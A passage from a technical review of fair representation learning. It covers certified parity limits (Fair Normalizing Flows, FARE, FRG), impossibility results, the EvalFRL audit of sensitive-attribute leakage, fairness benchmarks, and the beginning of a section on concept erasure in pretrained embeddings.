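$$P\Big(\max_g \Delta_{DP}(g) \le T\Big) \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

The maximum covers every classifier g that uses only the code. The owner has to specify the measure of unfairness, the limit T, the probability 1 − ε and the population the sample came from. A probability of 95% means that if the owner drew many samples and calculated a limit from each, at least 95% of those limits would be correct for all vendors. It does not mean that 95% of vendors will be fair.

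Jovanović and colleagues set five requirements for a practical certificate. It must hold with high probability for the owner's actual sample, account for the sample's limited size, make no assumptions about the data's distribution, and cover every type of classifier. It must also be below 1 on real data, since no parity gap can exceed 1. They argue that every earlier method fails at least one of these requirements.

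The total variation distance between the groups' codes would be an ideal limit, but an owner cannot calculate it for an ordinary neural encoder. Many different records can produce the same code, so the owner has no practical way to work out how common each code is in each group.

### Fair Normalizing Flows: encoders that can run backwards

Balunović and colleagues solve this problem with normalizing flows, neural networks whose every step is reversible. Their method, Fair Normalizing Flows, uses one network for each group. Since a code comes from exactly one record in each group, its density follows from that record's density:

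$$p_{Z_s}(z) = p_s\big(f_s^{-1}(z)\big)\left|\det \frac{\partial f_s^{-1}(z)}{\partial z}\right|$$

Here f_s is the encoder for group s, and the determinant corrects for how much the encoder stretches or squeezes the space around z. For example, suppose one feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the first group and between 0 and 2 in the second. The encoder could leave the first group's values alone and halve the second's. This raises the second group's density from 0.5 to 1, so the two groups' codes have exactly the same distribution, and everyone keeps their rank within their group.

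Once the densities are known, the owner can construct the best possible adversary, which guesses whichever group has the higher density at z. The owner then encodes a sample from each group and measures how well this rule separates them. By the paper's formula, about 87,000 draws from each group are enough to estimate the distance to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. The owner can easily generate that many from the density model.

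For categorical data, the encoder that best matches the groups sorts each group's possible records by probability and gives records with the same rank the same code. Suppose three possible records have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in one group and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 in the other. Sorting pairs 0.5 with 0.4, 0.3 with 0.3, and 0.2 with 0.3, which cuts the distance between the two groups' distributions from 0.2 to 0.1. But the paired records may have different labels, which would reduce accuracy. Balunović and colleagues therefore also construct an encoder that pairs records only if they have the same predicted label, and they choose randomly between the two encoders in a proportion that the owner sets.

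On Adult, they compared their method with adversarial training. The recovery figures are for guessing S:

| Method | Accuracy on income | Recovery by the type of adversary used in training | Recovery by a later test | Calculated limit on recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAFTR | 86.1% | 72.1% | 84.6% | none |
| Maximum entropy | 85.9% | 50.0% | 85.2% | none |
| Fair Normalizing Flows | 84.4% | – | 59.6% | 61.1% |

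The later test used a larger network on LAFTR's codes and rescaled the codes from the maximum entropy method. If the sensitive attribute can be recovered with a balanced accuracy of at most 61.1%, any later classifier's parity gap is at most 2 × 0.611 − 1, or about 0.22.

On Health, the method reduced a classifier's parity gap from 0.39 to 0.08, while accuracy fell by 3.9%. An encoder trained for transfer to new tasks reduced the distance between the groups from 0.99 to 0.31, and accuracy at predicting metabolic conditions fell only from 75.4% to 73.1%. On a dataset about crime, accuracy fell much more, from 85% to 69%, when the distance was reduced from 1.00 to 0.23.

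But these limits apply to estimated densities, and density is hard to estimate for records with many features. Balunović and colleagues dropped uninformative features to make it easier. They prove that if each group's estimate is within η/2 of the truth in total variation distance, the true distance between the codes exceeds the calculated one by at most η, but an owner usually can't calculate η. They also trained new adversaries to test the limits, and none exceeded them significantly, although a stronger adversary might. The encoder removes the differences between groups that appear in the density estimates, so the remaining risk comes from differences the estimates miss.

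The owner also needs to know each new person's S to choose the right network. Anyone who has the encoder and knows a person's S can recover the original record from the code, so the owner has to keep the encoder secret if the records are private.

### Limiting the information about S

Gupta and colleagues use mutual information, I(Z;S), which measures how much a code reduces uncertainty about S. It is zero only if the code and S are independent. If π is the share of people with S = 1, they prove that every classifier's parity gap Δ satisfies

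$$I(Z;S) \ge (1-\pi)\,f(\pi\Delta) + \pi\,f((1-\pi)\Delta)$$

where f is an increasing function, close to V²/2 for small values of its argument V. A limit on the information therefore implies a limit on the gap.

The limit is loose. With equal groups, the earlier three-value code contains 0.030 nats of information about S (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). The theorem then gives a limit of 0.49, but the largest possible gap is 0.20. Most of this excess is avoidable. The proof bounds the gap by the sum of the absolute differences between the groups' distributions, but the gap is at most half that sum (the total variation distance). Replacing Δ with 2Δ on the right-hand side lowers the limit to 0.24.

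Estimating the information is harder. Gupta and colleagues split it into two parts:

$$I(Z;S) = I(Z;X) - I(Z;X \mid S)$$

The program calculates an upper limit on the first part from how far each person's distribution of codes is from a fixed prior, as in a variational autoencoder. It calculates a lower limit on the second part by contrastive estimation, which trains a scoring function to pick out a person's own code from those of other people in the same group. The better the function does this, the more information the code must contain about the person beyond their group. This method doesn't need a decoder to rebuild the whole record.

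In practice, they double the weight on the second part because this gives better results, so the quantity the program minimises is no longer an upper limit on the information. Jovanović and colleagues add that the method does not account for sampling errors in its estimates. The theorem is sound, but the owner never gets a guaranteed upper limit on I(Z;S).

In the experiments, S was gender for Adult and age in nine bands for about 51,000 patients from Heritage Health. The paper plots accuracy against the parity gap and scores each method by the area between its curve and the worst possible result, with a maximum of 1. The method scored 0.307 on Adult, against 0.251 for L-MIFR and 0.155 for LAFTR. On Health it scored 0.319, against 0.202 for L-MIFR. This is good evidence that the method balances accuracy and observed fairness better, but the paper gives no certified limit for any individual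 code.

### FARE: a finite number of codes

Jovanović and colleagues make the distance easy to estimate by allowing only k possible codes. Their method, FARE, trains a decision tree, which sorts people into cells by asking a series of questions about their features. Everyone in a cell gets the same code. When choosing each question, the program minimises

$$(1-\gamma)\,\text{Gini}_Y + \gamma\,(0.5 - \text{Gini}_S)$$

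Gini impurity is highest when a cell contains an even mix of labels or groups, and zero when everyone in it has the same one. The first term favours cells whose members have the same label, and the second favours cells with a mix of groups. The owner sets γ to balance the two terms. The tree uses only the features X, so the owner doesn't need S to encode new people.

Let p_i be the share of people in cell i, q_i(s) the share of that cell's members who belong to group s, and q(s) that group's share of the whole population. The best possible adversary's balanced accuracy is

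$$B = \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \max\left(\frac{q_i(0)}{2q(0)},\; \frac{q_i(1)}{2q(1)}\right)$$

and the largest parity gap is 2B − 1. FARE calculates an upper limit on B in three steps:

1. It uses the training data to put a confidence interval around each group's share of the population.
2. It uses separate validation data to put a confidence interval around the mix of groups in every cell. The permitted error is divided among the cells, so that all the intervals hold together.
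3. It averages the resulting cell limits over the test data and adds a margin for sampling error in the sizes of the cells.

The permitted errors are 0.5%, 4% and 0.5%, so the certificate holds with at least 95% probability.

For the three-value code with equal groups, the calculation gives these limits if the sample shares happen to match the true ones:

| People used in each step | Certified limit | True largest gap |
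|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

A small lender could therefore have a reasonably fair code but be unable to certify it. Jovanović and colleagues found the same pattern on ACSIncome, where the limits were tighter for the whole United States (1.4 million training records) than for California (166,000).

More cells usually improve accuracy but raise the limit. The table shows results from two groups of settings, one that favours fairness and one that favours accuracy. Each entry gives the accuracy, the observed parity gap and the certified limit:

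| Maximum cells | Favouring fairness | Favouring accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73.5%, 0.001, 0.028 | 78.6%, 0.081, 0.138 |
| 8 | 77.3%, 0.007, 0.041 | 80.2%, 0.080, 0.163 |
| 20 | 77.4%, 0.008, 0.072 | 81.0%, 0.062, 0.229 |
| 50 | 77.7%, 0.004, 0.082 | 81.2%, 0.058, 0.303 |

In the last column, the observed gap fell while the limit more than doubled. The limit rose because smaller cells have wider confidence intervals, and perhaps also because a finer code gives a hostile vendor more information to exploit. The settings that favour accuracy widen the intervals further, because they keep only a tenth of the training data for validation instead of half. Going from 8 cells to 50 gained one point of accuracy but nearly doubled the limit, which seems a bad trade for an owner who mainly wants the guarantee.

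Even with the best settings, FARE was up to 1.5% less accurate than a classifier using the original features. It also did less well on some new tasks. When predicting metabolic conditions on Health with an observed gap of at most 0.20, it was 69.8% accurate, while Fair Normalizing Flows was 75.0% accurate. FARE's certified limit for that code was 0.48. For another condition, a classifier with an observed gap below 0.05 used a code whose certified limit was 0.57.

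Jovanović and colleagues exclude LFR from their definition because LFR assigns people to prototypes at random. But the calculation needs only a sample of codes and groups, so it should also work for LFR if the owner draws one prototype per person and releases nothing else.

Each certificate has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, and an owner who picks the encoder with the lowest of 100 certificates is more likely to get one that is too low by chance. The owner can avoid this by choosing the encoder first and then calculating its certificate on new data, or by dividing the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of encoders.

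### Letting the user choose the limit

With FARE, the owner trains an encoder and then finds out what limit it can certify. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, reverse the order. The owner first chooses a limit ε and a permitted failure probability δ. Their method, FRG, then works as follows:

1. It sets aside 10% of the training data.
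2. On the rest, it trains a variational autoencoder that it expects to satisfy the limit. It doubles its estimate of the upper confidence limit during training, because repeated use of the same data makes the estimate too optimistic.
3. It fixes the encoder and trains an adversary to guess S from the codes.
4. It applies the adversary to the data it set aside and calculates a confidence interval for the adversary's parity gap.
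5. If the whole interval is within the limit, it returns the encoder. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

The program does not try again with the same test data, since an unfair encoder would eventually pass by luck.

The adversary's task follows from an identity for yes-or-no predictions:

$$\Delta_{DP} = \frac{|\text{Cov}(\hat{Y}, S)|}{\text{Var}(S)}$$

The variance of S is fixed, so the classifier with the largest parity gap is the one whose predictions have the largest absolute covariance with S.

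The test compares pairs of people, one from each group. On Adult, the held-out data would contain about 800 women, enough for about 800 pairs. If the adversary gave about half of each group a positive prediction, the confidence interval would extend about 0.04 on either side of the observed gap at δ = 0.1. Certifying a limit of 0.08 would then require an observed gap below 0.04. Luo and colleagues use Student's t-test, which assumes the sample is large enough for the average to be approximately normal. Hoeffding's inequality avoids that assumption but would widen the margin to about 0.09.

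The experiments tested FRG on Adult and Health with gender as S, and on California income data with marital status as S. They set δ to 0.1 and ran 20 trials for each limit. The limits ranged from 0.04 to 0.16 on Adult and Health and from 0.16 to 0.48 on the income data. FRG stayed within the limit in at least 90% of trials and returned an encoder in at least 90%. Several other methods satisfied the limit on validation data but often exceeded it on test data. The main measure of predictive performance was the area under the ROC curve rather than accuracy. This area depends on how well a classifier ranks people. FRG tended to do better on this measure than other methods that reliably stayed within the limit, including FARE.

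Twenty trials are too few to confirm a 10% failure rate. Even zero failures would be consistent with a true rate of almost 14%.

A more serious problem is that the guarantee assumes the trained adversary is the best possible one. The t-test allows for sampling error in that adversary's gap, but not for a better adversary that training failed to find. LAFTR's bound has the same weakness, and collecting more data does not fix it. Luo and colleagues found that FARE's limits were several times larger than the ones they chose, but FARE's limits cover every classifier, so the two methods do not offer the same protection.

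The probability is calculated over all runs, and a run that returns "No Solution Found" counts as a success. If FRG returned an encoder in only 20 of 100 runs and 10 of those encoders exceeded the limit, the failure rate would be 10%, as promised, but half of the returned encoders would be too unfair. This did not matter in the experiments, where FRG nearly always returned an encoder, but it could matter for an owner who sets a very low limit with little data.

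### When the population changes

All these guarantees apply only to the population the owner sampled. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, argue that this makes the search for a universally fair code "basically a futile effort". They prove that any classifier that does not treat everyone alike has a parity gap close to 1 on some population.

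A classifier that doesn't give everyone the same decision must accept someone in one group and refuse someone in the other. In a population where half the people are like the person it accepts and half are like the person it refuses, it accepts everyone in one group and nobody in the other. Any code with more than one value permits such a classifier, so no useful code can guarantee parity for every population.

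A change in the groups' sizes alone cannot break parity, because parity compares rates within each group. The mix of people within a group has to change, as it does in Lechner and colleagues' proof. Their example describes only a change in sizes, from a training set with 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other to a bank branch with 80 applicants from the first and 37 from the second.

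The damage depends on how far that mix moves. If the distribution of codes in the two groups shifts by total variation distances of η₀ and η₁, the triangle inequality gives a new limit:

$$\Delta_{DP} \le T + \eta_0 + \eta_1$$

For example, suppose a code has two values and each group is split evenly between them, so T could be zero. At one branch, 70% of the first group's applicants have the first value, but only 40% of the second group's do. The shifts are 0.2 and 0.1, and a bank that accepts only people with the first value has a parity gap of 0.3, exactly the new limit. The guarantee is therefore weaker but still useful after a modest shift, as long as the owner knows how large the shift could be.

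### Equalized odds on unknown tasks

Lechner and colleagues' second main result holds even if the population stays the same. They prove that a code that lets vendors predict two different outcomes perfectly cannot also guarantee equalized odds for every classifier on both tasks, unless the groups have equal base rates for both outcomes.

For example, suppose a code reveals who will repay a loan (60 of 100 people in the first group and 40 of 100 in the second) and who will move house next year (half of the repayers and half of the defaulters in each group). A vendor asked to predict moves could instead accept everyone who will repay. It would then accept 60% of the first group and 40% of the second, both among people who will move and among people who will stay. Adding the two differences gives an equalized odds gap of 0.4, while Lechner and colleagues average them, which gives 0.2. A vendor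 who wanted accuracy would predict the moves perfectly and have no gap, so the theorem mainly concerns hostile or careless vendors.

Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, look for approximate guarantees in an unchanged population. They point out that the equalized odds gap can still reach its maximum when a code hides S perfectly. Suppose a code has two values, and half of each group has each value. In the first group, everyone with the first value will repay and everyone else will default. In the second group, the reverse is true. A bank that approves people with the first value has no parity gap, but it approves every repayer in the first group and none in the second.

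This can happen because the code helps predict repayment only if the vendor knows S. Shen and colleagues therefore measure two properties of a code. The first, α, is a limit on the total variation distance between the groups' codes. The second, β, is 0 if the code predicts the label perfectly and 1 if it does not predict it at all. They prove that α and β together limit seven measures of unfairness, covering parity, error rates and calibration, and that each limit grows in proportion to α and β.

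The case of perfect prediction shows why. If the code reveals Y, a vendor could accept only the people with Y = 1 whom some other classifier accepts. This rule's acceptance rates, like any other rule's, differ between the groups by at most α, and so do the base rates. The true positive rate is the acceptance rate divided by the base rate, and algebra shows that it can differ between the groups by at most α divided by the larger base rate. If α is 0.05 and the larger base rate is 0.5, the equal opportunity gap is at most 0.1.

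When the base rates differ, α and β cannot both be zero. In the loan example, a code that reveals exactly who will repay has an α of at least 0.2, so the limit on the equal opportunity gap is at least a third. Shen and colleagues' calibration measures also cannot fall below half the difference in base rates, which is 0.1 here, for any code.

This guarantee is useful only if the vendor's outcome can be predicted from the code, and an owner who does not know the vendor's task cannot check this in advance because they cannot calculate β. The limits that Shen and colleagues calculated all held in their experiments. But they train with MMD in place of the total variation distance, and Jovanović and colleagues object that Shen and colleagues' certificates do not account for the error in that approximation.

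### Promises an owner can keep

An owner can promise a limit on the parity gap without knowing the vendor's task. For the Health code at the start of this section, the owner could say with 95% confidence that no classifier using only this code has a parity gap above 0.391 on patients from the sampled population. FARE supports that promise without relying on estimated densities or a well-trained adversary, but a limit of 0.391 may be too high to be useful.

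The limit may not hold for a new population, but the owner can recalculate it without retraining the encoder. The calculation needs only the codes and S for a sample from that population, although a branch with only 1,000 applicants would get a loose limit.

The data owner can certify a limit for equalized odds only if they know the label in advance. Jovanović and colleagues compute this limit by running the same calculation separately on people with Y = 0 and people with Y = 1. On the Health dataset, the limits for equalized odds loosened much faster as accuracy increased than the limits for demographic parity did.

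## Testing whether the attribute is really gone: the EvalFRL audit

Most methods for learning fair codes provide no certificate, so the data owner can only test for leftover information about S by trying to recover S, and the result depends on how hard the owner tries.

### A new classifier after the adversary has failed

An early warning came from Elazar and Goldberg (2018). In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, they trained networks on Twitter messages to predict either whether a message had contained positive or negative emojis or whether it had mentioned another user. An adversary tried to guess the writer's race, gender or age from the codes, and a gradient reversal layer trained the encoder to defeat it. Each group supplied half of the messages, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

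After 50 passes through the data, the adversary for sentiment and race was 49.0% accurate, which suggested that race was gone. Elazar and Goldberg then fixed the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same messages. It recovered race with 56.0% accuracy. The other combinations gave similar results, although the adversary ended close to 50% every time:

| Task | S | Recovery with no adversary in training | Recovery after adversarial training |
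|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

In the first row, adversarial training removed more than half of the classifier's advantage over guessing, but for gender it removed only about a sixth. If a classifier recovers the attribute 63.1% of the time, a vendor could produce a parity gap of 2 × 0.631 − 1, or about 0.26.

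These figures understate the problem, because the new classifier saw only messages that the encoder had trained on or that the researchers had used to monitor training. On codes for 166,000 unseen messages, recovery of race in the sentiment task rose from 56.0% to 59.7%.

Stronger adversaries helped only a little. Elazar and Goldberg trained a network to predict sentiment while hiding race, and enlarged the adversary's hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, but no larger size did better. Using five adversaries at once reduced recovery of race to 54.8%, but with ten, the network could not learn to predict sentiment.

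The 56% average also hides large differences between messages. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the sentiment experiment ten times, and at least nine of the ten new classifiers agreed on 946 of about 10,000 messages. They were right about 776 of those, or 82%. Race is an extreme case because the labels came from software that had used the writer's words and location. But gender and age, which the researchers took from people's profiles, also remained in the codes.

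### How EvalFRL works

Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues applied the same kind of test to tabular data on a much larger scale in *10 Years of Fair Representations* (2024). Their software, EvalFRL, tries to recover S with automated machine learning (AutoML), which tests many kinds of model and keeps the best.

The EvalFRL audit tested eight methods on six datasets: Adult, German Credit, COMPAS, a bank's marketing records, and ACSIncome for Alaska and for Hawaii. It included the two states because AutoML could predict race from the original features much better than a linear model could, so a linear test would have missed much of the information.

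For each method and dataset, EvalFRL does the following:

1. It splits the data at random, using two thirds for training, and repeats the whole procedure for 15 splits.
2. It tries 100 combinations of settings by threefold cross-validation and keeps the one that predicts the label best with no fairness penalty.
3. It retrains the method with those settings at 11 fairness weights, from 0 to 1. At 0 only the prediction loss counts, and at 1 only the fairness loss does.
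4. It extracts the codes, trains AutoML to predict S from them, and measures recovery on the test data.

Steps 2 and 3 take 312 fits for each of the 720 combinations of method, dataset and split, which accounts for the paper's total of about 225,000. The paper also counts about 110,000 AutoML fits, presumably about 14 models for each of the 7,920 sets of codes to test. That is more thorough than most published tests, but a determined vendor could do more.

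### Similar outcomes but different removal

Cerrato and colleagues measured the parity gap at 100 cut-offs and combined the results into one score. On most datasets, the eight methods achieved about the same balance of accuracy and parity. The main exception was the adversarial method, which did better than the others on COMPAS. A larger fairness weight generally made decisions more equal.

The recovery of S separated the methods much more clearly:

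| Method | What it uses | Its codes | Recovery of S at high fairness weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| BinaryMI | Limit on information about S | Random, two-valued | Near chance |
| DetBinaryMI | Limit on information about S | Rounded, not random | Near chance |
| VFAE | Variational autoencoder with MMD | Random | Near chance |
| ICVAE | Variational autoencoder with a limit on information | Random | Near chance |
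| LFR | Prototypes | Unrounded probabilities | Well above chance |
| DebiasClassifier | Adversary with gradient reversal | Unrounded | Well above chance |
| Deep Domain Confusion | MMD | Unrounded | Well above chance |
| NVP | Normalizing flows | Unrounded | Well above chance |

The adversarial method best shows the danger of releasing codes after checking only outcomes. On COMPAS, decisions based on its codes were among the most equal in the study, but AutoML could still recover race from the codes.

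Comparing VFAE with Deep Domain Confusion suggests that adding noise helps remove the sensitive attribute, since both methods penalise the MMD between the groups' codes but only VFAE adds noise. The two methods differ in other ways too, so this isn't a controlled test.

LFR's result applies only to the AIF360 version, which releases all the assignment probabilities even though the penalty matches only their averages. Cerrato and colleagues noticed that this version is deterministic, although they read the 2013 design as random. They did not test the safer option of drawing a single prototype.

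The study has several weaknesses:

- **The fairness weights are not comparable.** A weight of 0.8 can mean strong pressure in one method and weak pressure in another. At a weight of 1, a method gets no reward for predicting the label, so it can reach chance with codes that are useless. The methods without random codes were also generally more accurate. Comparing recovery at equal accuracy would have been fairer than comparing it at equal weights.
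- **The settings favour prediction.** EvalFRL chooses them before it adds any fairness penalty, so a method might remove more of S with a different network size or learning rate.
- **German Credit is a poor test.** Cerrato and colleagues use gender as S, but the standard release does not record sex reliably.

None of these weaknesses is likely to explain why S remained at nearly every weight on several datasets.

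### Can a deterministic network remove information?

Cerrato and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. A deterministic network always gives the same record the same code. If it is also one-to-one, no two different records share a code, and anyone who knew the network could in principle work back from the code to the record. The code must then contain exactly as much information about S as the record does:

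$$I(Z;S) = I(X;S)$$

No fairness penalty could change this, however large its weight. The theorem applies to networks with a one-to-one activation function, such as tanh or the sigmoid. According to the paper, it holds even when a layer has fewer outputs than inputs.

That addition is wrong in general. A one-to-one activation function does not make the whole layer one-to-one, because the layer first takes weighted sums of its inputs. Suppose a record has two features, where the first is unrelated to S and the second is S itself. A layer with the single output tanh(x₁) does not use the second feature, so the code contains no information about S even though tanh is one-to-one. Using both features does not avoid the problem, since tanh(x₁ + x₂) gives the records (1, 2) and (2, 1) the same code. Any continuous function that maps a region of space into fewer dimensions gives some different points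 the same value.

On a finite dataset, however, a narrow layer often is one-to-one. If the features are age and years of education, both whole numbers below 100, the sum

$$\text{age} + \frac{\text{education}}{100}$$

turns the record (40, 12) into 40.12, and nobody with a different record gets that number. Almost any other weights would also keep the records apart, because only special values make two of them coincide. Adult has fewer than 50,000 different records, so an ordinary network without rounding may well give each of them its own code. The theorem's conclusion can therefore hold for the data an owner actually has, even when its proof does not.

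But information that exists in this sense may be impossible to use. Suppose the code is a person's age in whole years plus S divided by a billion. In exact arithmetic, a vendor who looked at the ninth decimal place could identify everyone's group, and the total variation distance between the groups would be 1. But a standard 32-bit number has only about seven significant digits, so a computer would store 40.000000001 as 40 and lose S. Cerrato and colleagues acknowledge this limit of precision and add that a classifier may find S harder to recover even if the amount of information is unchanged. Small differences can still matter, though, and rescaling was enough for Gupta and colleagues to recover S from codes that had seemed to hide it.

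A method can be designed to remove this kind of information by rounding or adding noise. Rounding 40.12 to 40 deletes the years of education, and adding random noise of a few units makes them very hard to recover. This is consistent with the results of the four methods that approached chance.

The theorem does not explain all the failures, because some occurred in models where training could have removed the information about S. ReLU, a common activation function, turns every negative number into zero, so it is not one-to-one and the theorem does not cover it. When Cerrato and colleagues gave the adversarial method ReLU activations, S could still be recovered from its codes, and changing the fairness weight made little difference. NVP is also designed to break the one-to-one mapping, by collecting information about S in one latent variable and setting that variable to zero, but S remained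 in its codes on every dataset.

Adversarial training sometimes does much better. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) adds a gradient reversal layer to a network that makes predictions from tables. Boosted trees recovered S with an AUC of 0.746 from the untreated codes and 0.542 from the treated codes, where 0.5 means guessing. A different kind of classifier might recover more.

### Why outcomes can look equal while S remains

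Cerrato and colleagues suggest that some methods produce equal decisions because their classifiers are weak. If S and Y are correlated, an accurate classifier tends to accept more people from the group with the higher base rate. A less accurate one follows the labels less closely, so the groups' acceptance rates are closer together.

In the earlier loan example, 60% of one group and 40% of the other would repay. Suppose a bank's classifier is right about a share a of the people in every category, whatever their group and label. Its parity gap is then

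$$\Delta_{DP} = 0.2 \times (2a - 1)$$

With perfect accuracy the gap is 0.2. At 80% accuracy it is 0.12, at 60% it is 0.04, and at 50% it disappears. The bank could shrink the gap this way just by adding errors to its decisions, without changing the codes. A vendor with the same codes and a better classifier would bring the gap back, and a vendor who wanted to discriminate could produce a much larger one.

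Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FairSplit*, give a recent example. Their method divides the code into one part for prediction and another that is meant to collect information about S, and the classifier receives only the first part. They then trained a linear model and a neural network to recover gender from the input to each method's classifier. The figures are balanced accuracies on Adult:

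| Method | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 71.7% | 79.1% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 80.0% | 80.1% |
| MMD-B-Fair | 68.9% | 79.3% |
| FairSplit | 60.5% | 78.5% |

An owner who ran only the linear test would conclude that FairSplit removed more than half of the recoverable information, but the neural network recovered almost as much from FairSplit's codes as from the ordinary network's. In another test on Adult, FairSplit reduced the parity gap from 17.5–19.8 points to 1.0–3.3 points, depending on the length of the code. But with 78.5% recovery, a vendor could produce a gap of at least 57 points.

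Shkabrii and colleagues say that their method reduces dependence on S without removing it entirely, and their theorem limits the gap only for linear classifiers. The result for MMD-B-Fair is more surprising, because Deka and Sutherland had found that neural networks trained on its codes did no better than always guessing the majority group. The two studies used different versions of Adult. In their main comparison, Shkabrii and colleagues also required methods to keep most of the ordinary network's predictive performance, which probably ruled out the strongest penalties.

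On COMPAS, where S had four values and guessing would be right 25% of the time, the linear model predicted S correctly from FairSplit's codes 25.3% of the time and the neural network 35.2%. The codes can therefore still contain information about S even when a linear model predicts it only about as well as guessing.

### Which method comes first depends on the benchmark

Several large benchmarks compare the decisions that fairness methods produce. They cannot show which codes are safe to release, because they do not measure how well S can be recovered from the codes. Their results do show that a ranking of methods from one dataset, one split or one set of settings is unreliable.

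In *FFB*, Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) ran 45,079 experiments on methods that change how a model is trained. They began by noting that published accuracies on Adult differed by as much as 0.17 between five papers. Different data preparation explains some of this gap, and the 2013 accuracy formula may explain more.

The EvalFRL audit also found that some popular datasets are too noisy to show whether a method works. On German Credit, an ordinary network's parity gap between the sexes averaged 7.4 points over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 4.4. Its equalized odds gap averaged 14.5 points, with a standard deviation of 11.6. Because the gaps vary this much between runs, a method could appear to halve either one by luck.

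Penalizing the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a kernel measure of the dependence between predictions and S, gave the best balance of accuracy and fairness. It worked especially well on tabular data but less well on images. An adversary given only the predictions produced scattered results, and changing its weight had no consistent effect. LAFTR's fairness was the most stable during training, so adversarial methods differ in how unstable they are.

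Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Begins with Data*, used a wider range of data. They combined 44 tabular datasets with different choices of S to make 136 test cases, and ran seven methods and a baseline on five splits of each. Many methods changed a given measure by no more than 0.01 compared with logistic regression. LFR, adversarial debiasing and a method that searches over reweighted classifiers tended to rank well, but their ranks varied considerably and no method was consistently best. LFR sometimes failed to finish training or gave everyone the same label.

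Simson and colleagues then tried to predict where each method would work. How well the other features predict S mattered to the equalized odds gap for every method. Differences in base rates were critical for some methods and almost irrelevant for others. A method's result on Adult may therefore be a poor guide to its performance at a bank whose features predict S less well.

#### Tuning the baseline

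A fairness method can also look good because researchers compare it with a badly trained ordinary model. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) used more than 10,000 GPU hours to search for the best settings for every method, including the ordinary model, on seven image datasets. The choice of optimiser and learning rate clearly affected both accuracy and fairness, and the best optimiser differed between datasets.

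Many fairness methods did not reliably beat the well-tuned ordinary network. On celebrity photographs, LAFTR was 86.55% accurate and the ordinary network 86.57%, and their parity scores were almost the same. The most dependable method was RandAugment, which applies random changes to the training images and was not designed for fairness. It improved accuracy for both groups on all seven datasets.

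Tan and colleagues chose each method's settings to reduce the difference in accuracy between groups without harming either group. This is a demanding test for a method trained for demographic parity, because a difference in accuracy does not measure parity. A direct penalty on the parity gap did improve parity on the celebrity photographs by almost nine points, and it lowered accuracy by only one point.

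The study also shows that reporting results on the same data used to choose settings can be misleading. DFR, which retrains a network's final layer, improved accuracy for both groups on all seven validation sets but on only two test sets.

#### Cut-offs and random starts

The classifier's cut-off can matter as much as the method, and changing it can make the same model look fairer on one measure and less fair on another. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026), an ordinary model on a version of Adult with altered base rates was 84% accurate at a cut-off of 0.5, with a parity gap of 0.24 and an equalized odds gap of 0.39. A cut-off of about 0.22, chosen on validation data, lowered accuracy to 78% and the equalized odds gap to 0.28, but raised the parity gap to 0.40.

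On a crime dataset with a test set of 400 rows, changing the random seed affected the equalized odds gap about as much as changing the method did. On the study's other datasets, methods differed more than seeds did, so a few runs may be enough on a large dataset but not on a small one.

Methods that adjust a finished model's decisions have the same problem. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) compared two of them and found that each was better in some cases. It also found no settings that were fair on every dataset.

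### What a sound evaluation reports

A sound evaluation reports how well S can be recovered from the codes separately from the fairness of decisions. The owner should freeze the encoder, rescale the codes, and then train several kinds of classifier to predict S from them, including at least one linear model, one neural network and one tree-based method.

The recovery figure needs to be compared with the score from guessing and the score from the original features. For two groups, balanced accuracy is the most useful measure because it converts directly into a parity gap.

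*Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026), a study of codes made from medical records, has a good protocol. It trains logistic regression and neural network classifiers to predict race in five categories from the codes, using 20,000 balanced examples for training, 2,500 to choose between classifiers and another 2,500 for the final score. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, with a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the test could detect a leak of a few points. The study also computes the codes in other ways, such as averaging over all the words, to check whether race has disappeared from the model's output generally or only from the version the developers treated.

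The final test should use people whose data neither the encoder nor the test classifiers were trained on, because Elazar and Goldberg recovered more sensitive information from messages outside the encoder's training data. It should also use exactly what the vendor will receive.

To check that the test can give the right answer, Cerrato and colleagues recommend using data whose distributions are known in advance. They suggest particle physics, where researchers understand precisely how the data arise. In a first trial, they used two sets of collision data that a network should treat alike. As the fairness weight increased, BinaryMI's outputs for the two sets became more similar, while the adversarial method's outputs moved further apart.

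For decisions, the owner should report the full trade-off curve, because a single point depends on the chosen weight and cut-off. The curve should include a constant prediction and an ordinary model tuned with the same effort, and show the spread over several splits and random starts. The owner should choose settings using only validation data. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) proposes a standard form for describing a fairness method, including whether it handles only one binary attribute, whether the user can adjust its strength, and whether it offers any guarantees.

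Even if every test classifier fails, a promise that covers every vendor still needs a certificate.

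## Removing attributes from the embeddings of pretrained models

The encoders in the EvalFRL audit were trained to represent people and remove S at the same time. Many data owners now skip that training and use pretrained models instead. For example, an employer sorting job applications can run the text of each one through a large language model and train a small classifier on the resulting list of numbers, called an embedding.

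An embedding is a latent code, but the company that trained the model usually made no attempt to hide S, and the data owner can rarely afford to retrain the model. The owner can still match the groups' distributions by transforming the finished embeddings before releasing them, which researchers call concept erasure.

### Deleting the directions that reveal S

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection. The program trains a linear classifier to guess S from the embedding x. The classifier's score depends only on the weighted sum wᵀx, so the program deletes the part of every embedding that lies along w:

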